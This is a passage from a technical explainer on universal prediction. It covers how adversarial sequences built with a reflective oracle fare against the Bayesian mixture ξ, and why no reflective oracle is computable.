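The machine can now build the usual adversarial sequence, with the same shrinking errors as in the construction against M. As with M, ξ's loss on the first n bits stays within a constant of n, and its forecasts converge to 1/2. No machine with access to O prints this sequence with certainty, because ξ would then learn to predict it.

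Dawid's sequence against ξ has a 1 whenever the forecast is below 50% and a 0 otherwise, including at exact ties. Computing it may require a stronger oracle than 0′, but similar bounds hold. The forecasts still converge to 50% and, by Kusum's theorem, half the bits are 1s in the long run.

### The same adversary with the reflective oracle

Suppose a machine A uses O to try the same attack. At each step, A queries O on whether ξ's probability for a 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A is on the list of machines, so ξ dominates the measure A produces. Therefore, with probability 1, ξ's forecasts on A's output converge to A's actual probabilities.

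Whenever ξ's forecast is above 1/2, A is certain to print 0, and whenever it is below 1/2, A is certain to print 1. Either way, the forecast differs from A's probability by more than 1/2, so this can happen only finitely many times. From some step on, ξ's forecast must be exactly 1/2. The oracle's answers to A's questions are then random, and A's probability of printing a 1 also converges to 1/2.

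The oracle's freedom at the boundary allows the forecast to be exactly 1/2. Suppose A's share of the mixture has reached 60%, and the remaining measures together assign probability 0.45 to a 1.

| Oracle's answer to "is ξ's probability for a 1 above 1/2?" | A's probability for a 1 | ξ's forecast for a 1 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always yes | 0 | 0.18 | no, the forecast is below 1/2 |
| always no | 1 | 0.78 | no, the forecast is above 1/2 |
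| yes with probability 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.50 | yes |

If A's share were very small, ξ's forecast might be above 1/2 whatever A did. A would then print 0 with certainty, and each success would increase its share until its behaviour began to affect the forecast.

ξ loses about 1 bit per step on A's output, but so does the measure that describes A exactly, and ξ's regret against that measure is bounded. Running A again gives different bits, because the oracle answers afresh each time. The machine with 0′ breaks every near-tie by a fixed rule and always prints the same sequence. This is why another machine with 0′ can predict the sequence perfectly, while no machine with O can do much better than ξ on A's output.

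### The choice of oracle

No reflective oracle is computable. If a program could compute the oracle's answer probabilities, it could also compute ξ's forecasts. Putnam's proof would then give a computable sequence that ξ does not learn, which is impossible because ξ learns every computable sequence.

The definition also leaves some answers open. For example, suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or answer at random with equal chances, and all three are consistent. The same freedom appears in games with several Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone). Fallenstein and colleagues show that for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the players follow it.

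A machine that never prints anything constrains the oracle even less, so the oracle may complete it with any forecasts at all. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every measure belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. So for any sequence, including the one that 0′ computes against ξ, there is a reflective oracle whose predictor learns it. That predictor also has an adversarial sequence, which a device with access to the new oracle's answer probabilities can compute. No single reflective oracle covers every sequence, because there are only countably many machines.

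All these classes contain the computable measures, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether they share any others. The predictor can use any reflective oracle if the source of the data uses none. If the source uses a reflective oracle, ξ's guarantee for that source assumes that the predictor uses the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption reasonable for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, but hard to justify for separate players.
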